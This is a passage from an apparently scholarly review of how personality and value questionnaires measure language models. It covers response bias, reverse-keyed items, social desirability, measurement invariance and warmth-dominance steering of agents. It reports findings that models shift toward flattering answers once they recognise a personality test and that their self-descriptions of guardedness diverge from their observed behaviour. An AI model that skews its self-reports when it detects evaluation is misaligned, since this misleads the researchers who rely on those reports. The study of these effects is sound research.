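The study also covered 24 measures of risk preference, some of them questionnaires and others choices between gambles. In a gamble, the label on the risky option plays the role of keying. A model that prefers risk should pick the risky option whether it is labeled A or B, while a model that prefers the letter B will pick B either way.

With the five Big Five scales, this made 29 instruments, ranging from entirely one-sided to fully balanced. For each one, Meyer and colleagues flipped the reverse-keyed answers and computed the average correlation between items. Researchers normally read a high average as a sign that the items measure the same thing. The average correlated with the proportion of reverse-keyed items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average was 0.61, and Cronbach's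 alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, their average fell to about zero, and alpha was −0.52 for one of the behavioral tasks.

A response bias would produce this pattern. When every item is keyed the same way, a bias makes all the answers rise and fall together. When half the items are reverse-keyed, flipping those answers makes about half of the item pairs correlate negatively, and the negative correlations cancel the positive ones. If the answers reflected a trait, the items would still correlate positively after the flipping. High reliability on a one-sided questionnaire is therefore almost no evidence about whether the models in a group differ on the trait.

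Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted its answer, and which way the response scale ran. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

The bias also affects the profile of a single model. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the model's score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) · b

A model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 0.8 toward agreement would score 3.8 on forward-keyed items alone and 2.2 on reverse-keyed items alone, so a researcher could make it look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

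Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on the 14 instruments that have both kinds of item. On their index of average bias, the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, with an average of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. The human figure was 0.09, but this understates individual people's bias because it comes from scores averaged over the whole sample, in which tendencies to agree and to disagree cancel out.

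The formula also shows a limit of the study's main claim. On a balanced questionnaire, p is close to one half, so the bias nearly disappears from the score. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so only a tenth of a model's bias enters its score. Bias accounts for 84 per cent of the variation between models in the two raw averages but, by my calculation, only about 5 per cent of the variation in the final score. The word "artifact" in the title therefore seems too strong for balanced questionnaires, though right for one-sided ones. The rest of a balanced score may still be unimportant, since the models differ little on it.

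### Differences between models and opposition within one model

Each model can treat opposite items as opposites even when the correlation across models is positive. Suppose one model averages 4.6 on forward-keyed agreeableness items and 2.2 on reverse-keyed ones, and another averages 3.8 and 1.4. Both accept the agreeable statements and reject the disagreeable ones, and both have a trait level of 4.2. They differ only in bias, so the correlation across the two models is +1.

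The test therefore compares two kinds of difference between respondents. If developers train all their models toward a similar character, the trait varies little and even a modest bias will dominate. This cannot be the whole story for this panel, because Meyer and colleagues report that the models cluster near the midpoint of every trait, which means that a typical model gave similar average ratings to opposite items. But it may well describe stronger models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory:

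| Trait | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The standard version of this inventory has 44 items, 16 of them reverse-keyed. A model that answered 5 to every item would score about 3.5 on average, and one that answered 1 to every item would score about 2.5. GPT-5 could not have scored 4.69 on conscientiousness or 2.11 on neuroticism without answering opposite items differently.

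Models also treat opposites as opposites when they play different people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer workplace questionnaires as those employees. In all 31 models they checked, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on attitudes to change were negatively correlated. These items measure an attitude rather than a Big Five trait, but the test works the same way.

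This is consistent with the result for models without personas. The trait varies across personas because the researcher supplied personas with different jobs and backgrounds. If a model's bias is the same for every persona, it shifts all the averages equally and has no effect on the correlation. So the models can act out people who differ along a two-ended scale, even though the scale poorly describes how the models differ from each other.

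The result covers only models' answers to questionnaires and simple gambles, so it also doesn't show that they lack such traits in the rest of their behavior. There is good evidence that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to other behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 statements about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. About half were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models rated each statement 30 times, and 100 of the statements formed five stable factors.

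Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores differed by at most 0.22 on the retained statements. This looks much better than the results with human questionnaires, but selecting the statements probably helped, because those that models answered inconsistently were less likely to load clearly on a factor. Two of the factors, boldness and verbosity, also had few reverse-keyed statements left.

Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the five factors. These ratings correlated with the models' questionnaire answers at only 0.09 on average. Guardedness, meaning caution and refusal, is the most informative case. Human raters and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were more guarded (r = 0.63), so the models do seem to differ in guardedness. But the models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated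 at −0.14 with the human ratings. A questionnaire can be balanced and reliable and still miss a real difference in behavior. Models may therefore still differ along two-ended traits that can be found only by observing their behavior.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, give another reason to think that models differ in more than how they use a rating scale. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, producing about 75 million ratings. They separated four sources of variation: what all the models agree on, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, its particular judgments of particular words, and noise. The particular judgments accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine a word seems. The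 best predictor of a model's peculiarities on one quality was its own peculiarities on the others. These results do not show that the differences between models have two opposed ends.

### Agreement bias and socially desirable answering

Two distortions are easy to confuse here. Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Socially desirable answering is a tendency to claim good qualities and deny bad ones, so it depends on the content. Here is how each would change the answers of someone who is exactly average in neuroticism:

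| Distortion | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement bias | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Socially desirable answering | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A balanced questionnaire removes the effect of indiscriminate agreement from the score, but not the effect of desirable answering. The two also affect the forward-reverse test differently. If some models give more desirable answers than others, their averages on opposite items move in opposite directions, which makes the correlation more negative. Desirable answering therefore cannot explain the positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found.

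Agreement bias does not explain them well either, at least if it means a general lean toward "yes", because some of the 56 models leaned toward the upper end of the scale and others toward the lower end. The lean was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and gambles. Meyer and colleagues leave its cause open.

Other studies disagree about the direction. Contreras cites an early study of three models that agreed with opposite statements by up to 1.5 scale points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a much smaller lean toward agreement. Measured relative to people, the lean averaged 0.24 human standard deviations and was positive for 29 of 37 models, with Claude Sonnet 5 at −0.54 and Nova 2 Lite at +1.26. The larger distortion in their data was that models avoided the ends of the scale. Models' answers within one completed questionnaire had a standard deviation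 of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for people.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no tendency toward agreement. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several phrasings, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", whether it is valid, and whether the model disagrees that it is valid. Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", even where "no" signals agreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

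I think something other than a lean toward "no" explains the published counts. In the neutral English version, the models chose the first of the two options between 1,768 and 2,985 times out of 3,394. When Braun asked whether they disagreed with that option, answering "no" meant the same thing as choosing it, so a lean toward "no" should have produced more of these answers. Every model gave fewer, between 269 and 1,605. The models endorsed the option less often under both the "agree" and "disagree" phrasings than in the neutral version. They may tend to reject statements, or they may tend to pick whichever option comes first, which would raise the neutral counts.

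The evidence on social desirability is more consistent. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. When GPT-4 received one question at a time, it scored near the middle of most scales. With 20 at a time, its agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift in the desirable direction was 1.20 human standard deviations. Every model shifted in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Increasing the batch from one question to ten produced a shift of 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.98 for Llama 3.

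The likely cause is that a longer batch makes it obvious that the questions are a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five questions with over 90 per cent accuracy, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models learn this tendency from human text and from the stage of training that rewards answers people like.

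Salecha and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaire so that all the items were keyed in the same direction. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when every item was forward-keyed and 0.54 when every item was reverse-keyed. If the models had only become more likely to agree with any statement, the reverse-keyed version would have shifted their scores in the undesirable direction. The negations in the reverse-keyed version may explain the drop from 1.15 to 0.54 better than agreement bias does. Agreement bias would have put the shift on the ordinary questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, between those two figures, but it was 1.22.

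These models date from 2024 or earlier, but GPT-5's scores follow a similar pattern except on extraversion. They are more desirable than the human average on four traits and about average on extraversion. A general bias toward desirable answers would presumably raise extraversion too, so training for a particular kind of assistant may explain some of the profile.

Meyer and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found answers least skewed toward social desirability. Models that see the whole questionnaire at once might separate opposite items more sharply, but partly because they can identify it as a test.

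### Forced choice and other remedies

Meyer and colleagues recommend balanced questionnaires, or a statistical model that estimates trait and bias separately. They also suggest an easier method, reversing the response scale on half of the items, which nobody seems to have tested yet. They did test reversing it on every item, which does not help because a bias toward one end of the scale still shifts all the answers in the same direction. None of these methods would reduce socially desirable answering.

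Forced-choice questions might reduce socially desirable responding. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* compared ordinary ratings with a format in which the model picks which of two statements describes it better and rates by how much. The 60 statements form 30 pairs, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The statements in each pair describe different traits but are almost equally desirable, with a largest gap of 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 9.

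Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction produced a significant shift toward desirable answers in all 45 combinations of model and trait, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant with matched pairs.

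The matched pairs recovered the assigned profiles somewhat less accurately than the ratings did, though most models still reached a correlation of 0.50 or more with the true scores. This may be partly because there were only 30 comparisons but 60 ratings. Having fewer comparisons could also exaggerate the benefit of matched pairs, since the study measures each shift relative to how much it varies across personas, and noisier scores make that ratio smaller. Even so, a fall from 45 significant shifts to 4 is probably too large for noise to explain. The study used personas and told them to fake, so it is less clear how well the method would work for models' default behavior.

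Forced choice also has a response bias. A model cannot agree with both statements in a pair, but it can favour the one on the left or labelled A, as many models did in the gambles. *GYROval* cites a study in which models' survey answers became close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. It also cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. Swapping the positions in half of the trials would counter this bias, as reverse-keyed items do for agreement bias.

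Matched pairs, however, are unsuitable for testing whether models treat the two ends of a trait as opposites. The ends usually differ in desirability, so they can rarely form a pair, and the format does not measure each end separately. Separate ratings of opposite items are still necessary, and researchers who already use a balanced questionnaire need only publish each model's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages alongside its score.

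## Factor structure and measurement invariance between people and models

A balanced questionnaire keeps most of a response bias out of a model's score, but the score may still mean something different than it would for a person. Psychologists face this problem whenever they use a test in a new country or age group. They check for measurement invariance, which means the test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. If it holds, two respondents with the same trait level will tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to.

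### What has to be equal

The usual model describes each item by a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is unobserved, and here it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in people. The intercept is the expected score at a trait level of 0. The loading is how much the expected score rises per unit of the trait, and the error covers everything else.

Suppose an extraversion item, rated from 1 to 5, has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 in people, but an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.4 in models. Leaving out the error, the same scores then imply these trait levels:

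| Score | Trait level of a person | Trait level of a model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If a person and a model both score 3.8, they look equally extraverted, but the person is well above the human average and the model is below it. Differences between scores are also misleading, because going from 3.8 to 4.2 takes an increase of half a unit of extraversion in people and a whole unit in models.

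Invariance comes in levels, each of which adds a requirement:

| Level | What is equal in both groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Describing both groups with the same traits |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how a trait relates to other traits and to behavior |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the size of the errors | Reading differences in the spread of scores as differences in the trait |

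The standard test is a confirmatory factor analysis of people and language models together. Researchers first require only the same factors in both groups, then equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and check how much the fit worsens at each step. By a common rule, a step fails if the comparative fit index (CFI) drops by more than 0.01. If the fit is already bad at the first step, there is no point in testing the stricter ones.

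A response bias that all models share raises the intercept of every item by the same amount, so it rules out scalar invariance. The test could miss this bias if all the items are keyed in the same direction, though, because a higher trait level would produce much the same answers. If models differ in bias, as Meyer and colleagues found, the bias acts like an extra trait that affects every item, and even configural invariance is in doubt.

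### Early tests on chat models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning them a persona, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they measured how far the average for forward-keyed items exceeded the average for reverse-keyed ones. This gap was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 points for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89 per cent of people.

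Each model answered the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 invented people, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. People's answers to this questionnaire form five clean blocks of items, one for each trait. No model's answers formed these blocks, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The table gives the results when the models could see their earlier answers.

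| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest reliability and the worst fit, so a high alpha is weak evidence that the items measure one trait. Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and these models. They did not test for equal loadings because no model's answers fit the human factor structure well enough.

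The evidence is weaker for GPT-4 than for the others. When each trait had a single factor, the factor model fit GPT-4's responses about as well as people's. Dividing each trait into three narrower ones raised the human CFI to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. A sample of 100 is small for 60 items and tends to make even a correct factor model fit badly, and the human samples were larger. The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different questionnaire.

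In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared about 400 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom. They gave the models no personas and varied only the temperature. The answers came from two questionnaires, one measuring six broad traits with 60 items and the other measuring four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty, with 42 items.

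GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to contain factors. On the 60-item questionnaire, the expected six factors fitted the human data only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). The same analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and produced no solution for GPT-4.

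Peereboom and colleagues then ran an exploratory factor analysis. In people, the factors mostly matched the theory. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. A response bias that varies from run to run would produce this result, because it groups items by the direction of their keying rather than by content.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, but its higher cruelty score was probably not caused by cruelty. Its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with its scores on honesty and humility (0.40 to 0.41), while in people these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. A researcher who compared only average scores would miss this difference.

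### The case against using human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) generalize from such results in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare a personality test on a language model to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", for example, should measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on openness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 repeated runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained about 6 per cent of the variance, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism.

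Human-like average scores are poor evidence of a human-like trait. In one reference sample, human averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that gave the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire would score about 3, which is in that range.

Their alternative is to start from how models differ, define traits that describe those differences, and build tests for those traits. Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible on people, such as changing the training data and checking whether the score changes as the theory predicts. This seems sensible, but a test written for models can still be invalid, as the mismatch between Contreras's questionnaire and the models' behavior showed.

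Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, review the evidence on whether language models meet six criteria that psychologists commonly require of a personality trait. A trait should be internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it should distinguish individuals, influence behavior and usefully summarise that behavior. They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six.

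The six verdicts are not equally well supported. Zierahn and colleagues themselves call the evidence on stability over time insufficient and the evidence on behavior mixed. Part of their evidence on consistency is that models change their answers when told to adopt a personality, but an actor would do the same, and nobody would infer that the actor has no personality. The stronger evidence is that answers change with the wording of the question when the prompt assigns no role. Their point about usefulness is also strong for some items. For example, a model has no belongings to leave around, so it is hard to say what its answer to an item about doing so means.

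Most models reportedly have the same socially desirable profile, so they differ little from one another. The models could still have the traits, since uniformly kind people would also differ little in kindness.

### The case for valid scores

The most thorough evidence on the other side is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The study covers 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o.

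The models answered two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each model answered every item 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions, five ways of introducing the item and five answer formats. The self-descriptions are everyday remarks, such as liking to remodel homes, and mostly do not mention personality. Each prompt contained only one item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

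In the largest instruction-tuned models the scores behaved much as human scores should:

- Reliability: for GPT-4o, Cronbach's alpha on the 300-item questionnaire was at least 0.95 for every trait.
- Agreement between questionnaires: the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model.
- Relation to other qualities: in Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with the values of achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59), which also go with conscientiousness in people.

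All three sizes of Llama 2 without instruction tuning failed, with a correlation of about zero between the two questionnaires. The correlation was about 0.8 in the two larger chat versions. Good results therefore probably depend on how the model behaves, not just on the method.

Another test used prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels with adjectives such as "talkative". Four models answered the questionnaire and wrote social media posts, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The two measures correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. I read this mainly as evidence that a model follows the same personality instruction consistently in two tasks. The prompts also covered extreme levels of each trait, which tends to raise a correlation.

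Some of the structure is less humanlike than these figures suggest. In Flan-PaLM 540B, correlations between questionnaires averaged about 0.90 for the same trait and 0.39 for different traits, ignoring the sign. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the human traits as only weakly related. Different traits may correlate more strongly in the model partly because some prompts elicit more desirable answers on every trait.

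The researchers ran no invariance test, and they argue that ordinary factor analysis is unsuitable for their data because the profiles repeat the same 50 descriptions. They still tried an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". Just over 72 per cent of the items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45 per cent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral.

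Gregory Serapio-García also cautions against taking the scores at face value, because a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable "but behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks" (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, 2025).

### How the unit of analysis changes the answer

These studies used different units of analysis, so the variation they analysed came from different sources:

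| Study | What differed between respondents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, 2023 | 100 personas | High reliability, poor fit to the human factors |
| Peereboom and colleagues | Chance and temperature, in about 400 runs | No meaningful factors |
| Sühr and colleagues, 2026 | Chance, in 100 runs | A much lower loading than in people |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 50 personas, wording and answer format | Reliable scores that agree across questionnaires |
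| Meyer and colleagues | The model itself, 56 in all | Response bias outweighs the trait |

The equation shows why repeated runs of one model are a poor basis for factor analysis. If the model's level of a trait is fixed, loading × trait is the same number in every run. It cannot be separated from the intercept, so the loading cannot be estimated, however strongly the trait affects the answers. Only the error varies between runs, so the resulting factors are meaningless. The same would probably be true if one person filled in a questionnaire many times in a short period.

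We would expect both the missing factors in Peereboom and colleagues' study and the loading of 0.25 in the position paper if the models lacked the traits being measured, but also if their traits were perfectly stable. Peereboom and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that even if a model is like one individual, its honesty and its dark traits should still correlate negatively. But correlations across runs of one model reflect how it fluctuates, which need not follow the pattern of differences between people.

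Personas make the trait vary, so the loadings can be estimated, but those loadings describe how the model portrays people. Good results with personas can therefore coexist with the lack of structure in repeated runs.

The unit of analysis does not fully explain the disagreement, because the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues also used personas. Both groups found high reliability in their best models, and both found that the items only partly formed the human factors. They disagree mostly because Serapio-García and colleagues judged the models by whether total scores behaved sensibly, whereas Sühr and colleagues looked at individual items. Total scores can agree across two questionnaires even when many items measure a mixture of traits.

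### Invariance tests with simulated individuals

The fairest comparison pairs each simulated respondent with a real one, so that both groups contain the same mix of people. Zhang and Ma (2026) did this with newer models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They gave a model information about a real survey participant, such as demographics or answers to other questionnaires, and had it answer a Big Five questionnaire as that person.

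The method treats items as points in a network and links items that remain correlated after accounting for the others. It tests configural invariance by checking whether the same clusters of items appear in both groups, and metric invariance by checking whether each item is as well connected within its cluster in one group as in the other.

One study compared four models with people at seven amounts of input, using the 44-item questionnaire and a dataset of 2,058 Americans. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the five human clusters at all seven amounts, gpt-oss-120b at four, DeepSeek V4-Flash at three and Qwen 3.5 Plus at one. No comparison reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the loadings were often stronger in the simulated people, who may behave more consistently than real people do.

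In a second dataset, with 702 people and a 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half of the loadings differed, but the human answers did not form five clean clusters.

Zhang and Ma did not test whether intercepts were equal. They argue that models' answers vary so little that the test would fail almost automatically. For example, suppose people average 4.2 and 1.8 on two forward-keyed items, and a model halves every answer's distance from the midpoint of 3. The model's averages would be 3.6 and 2.4. The first is lower than people's and the second is higher, so no single difference in the trait could explain both. The failure would still matter, because the same score would mean different things in the two groups.

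*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the standard multi-group test of measurement invariance on real and simulated answers to a four-factor questionnaire. The configural model narrowly missed an acceptable fit (CFI 0.894, RMSEA 0.099), and the stricter models fitted worse. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed this poor fit, because the real and simulated averages did not differ significantly on any of the four scales.

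Comparisons of loadings also need a random baseline. Tucker's φ, a common index of similarity, is the sum of the products of each item's two loadings, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in people and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a model, their order is reversed, but φ is still 0.86, which many researchers would call fair similarity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore compare φ with the values they get after shuffling the items.

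### Problems that human samples do not have

Newer models still often give the same answer when a question is repeated. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave ten commercial models questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, asking each question 20 times without personas. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77 per cent of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 to 54 per cent and DeepSeek V4 to 15 per cent. Raising the temperature does not always make answers vary. Sühr and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 1 in 2023, and the answers to most items still did not change.

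Refusals reduce the usable data further. They made up between 1 and 21 per cent of responses in Wightman and colleagues' study, and Contreras cites an earlier figure of nearly 30 per cent for standard human scales. Peereboom and colleagues removed refusals, while Sühr and colleagues counted them as neutral answers, which pulls the averages toward the midpoint and can alter the correlations.

Repeated use of one persona also shrinks the effective sample, by an amount that researchers can estimate. If n answers come in groups of m, and answers within a group correlate at r, the effective sample size is roughly

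n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Serapio-García and colleagues have 1,250 profiles in groups of 25 that share the same description. If profiles within a group correlated at 0.8, which is only a guess, the effective sample would be about 62.

Training data probably contains the well-known questionnaires, their scoring keys and articles about their factors, so a model could reproduce human loadings partly from that text. Peereboom and colleagues' dark-trait questionnaire appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, and it was the one on which both models' answers contained no factors. The models' unfamiliarity with the questionnaire could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that models rarely endorse dark traits, so their answers have little room to vary.

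Researchers have not agreed on what population of models a test should apply to. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on the same few base models. Studies have analysed anywhere from a handful of models to thousands. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may not suit the next.

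Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law would raise its average score much more than training it on chemistry, although neither would obviously make it more intelligent.

### Value questionnaires

Researchers disagree about whether value scales are invariant across human populations, a debate Wightman and colleagues summarise. Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Research on the 21 Schwartz items in the European Social Survey, however, supports metric invariance across countries. Metric invariance is enough to compare how values relate to other variables in different countries, but comparing countries' average values also requires equal intercepts.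 If equal intercepts are doubtful between two countries, they are even more doubtful between people and models.

Some comparisons do not need invariance. Wightman and colleagues compared each model's answers, question by question, with those of 50,116 survey respondents to measure how close they were. This measure of agreement needs invariance only if it is taken to mean that the model and the respondent hold a value equally strongly.

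It is unclear whether anyone has run a full invariance test of a Schwartz questionnaire on people and models. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues compared value maps, and a matching map is evidence of configural invariance at most. A map contains no information about intercepts, so a model could match the human map perfectly even if its average scores could not be compared with people's.

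Centring would interfere with such a test because each centred score can be calculated from the rest, which makes ordinary factor analysis of the full set unworkable. Researchers would have to use raw ratings and include a separate factor for the tendency to rate everything high or low. Adding such a factor gave the Big Five Inventory-2 an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit in people, but in the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues the analysis failed to reach a solution for any of the three language models.

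## Warmth and dominance in generated dialogue

No published study seems to have given a language model an interpersonal circle questionnaire, or fitted a circle to ratings of dialogue that a model wrote. These would be easy ways to check whether the circle's opposite segments and independent axes appear in language models. Researchers mostly use the two axes, warmth and dominance, to describe or set a model's manner, and assume the geometry holds.

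### The circle as a set of coordinates

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *PsychAdapter*, added a small set of trained weights to every layer of models such as Gemma 2B, so that five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, change the kind of text the model writes. They trained these weights on social media posts and blogs, using trait scores that a separate program had estimated from each text. To place text on the interpersonal circle, they convert warmth and dominance into two of the five numbers by a rotation of 22.5°:

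extraversion = cos(22.5°) · warmth − sin(22.5°) · dominance

agreeableness = sin(22.5°) · warmth + cos(22.5°) · dominance

As printed, these equations give a purely dominant character an agreeableness of 0.92 and an extraversion of −0.38, which describes someone rather submissive. The two trait names are probably swapped in the paper. Swapping them back makes the character extraverted and slightly disagreeable, as expected. The angle is still debatable, because Markey and Markey's positions for the two traits imply a rotation of about 45°. On their map, text meant to be purely dominant would land near 66°, about halfway from pure dominance to the gregarious-extraverted segment.

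Two psychologists who did not know the settings sorted text for single traits into low, neutral and high with 87.3 per cent accuracy. Vu and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "I like to" for each segment of the circle and judged that the results matched the theory, but they report no such blind test for the segments. Opposite segments receive the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the inputs already contain the opposition that a test would measure.

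*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the axes to control a simulated patient for medical training. Agency and communion each have five levels, which makes 25 combinations, and each level has a written description that goes into the prompt. After every message from the user, another model scores the user's agency and communion, and a program uses the scores to choose the patient's next levels. The two axes move separately because the designers assume that they are independent. However, the descriptions do not fully separate them, because one for low agency also includes warmth in the phrase "easily influenced, but polite and cooperative".

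Three experts with a background in psychology rated 109 German messages between patients and doctors on agency and communion, and agreed moderately well (intraclass correlations of 0.60 and 0.58). Pielage and colleagues used the median ratings to test how well models score messages. The best model on agency, Llama 3.3 70B, scored within one point of the experts' median for 73 per cent of messages. GPT-4.1 mini, which they chose for their user study, did so for at most a third of messages on agency but up to 73 per cent on communion.

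In that study, 40 people interacted with a simulated patient who began dominant and cold. As users stayed friendly, the patient became friendlier too. Interpersonal theory predicts this pattern and calls it complementarity: warmth invites warmth, and dominance invites submission. But the program is designed to make the patient respond this way. The expert ratings tested the scoring of messages, so they do not show whether the patient came across as warm or dominant as its prompt specified.

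A little evidence suggests that models can recognise the circle in other people's dialogue. *Social Orientation* (Morrill, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assign one of the eight segments to each of 30,021 comments by Wikipedia editors. On a sample, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 47 to 59 per cent. Most disagreements were between neighbouring segments. If errors fell evenly on the seven wrong segments, only 29 per cent would be neighbours, so GPT-4's labels probably reflect the rough order of the circle, even if they are unreliable for single comments.

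### Negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest dataset, from a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents running on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and the agents then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each, while dominant agents got more. The entrants filled in an interpersonal circle questionnaire about themselves, but the agents did not.

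Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, meaning that the effect of warmth on outcomes did not depend on dominance. This result doesn't show whether the two axes are independent in the agents' behavior, and the transcripts hint that they may not be. Subjunctive phrases, which present a proposal as a possibility and not a demand, became more frequent with warmth (r = 0.37) and less frequent with dominance (r = −0.41), so warm agents may also have sounded less dominant. But people wrote the prompts, and if they made the warm ones unassertive too, the pattern comes from their prompts.

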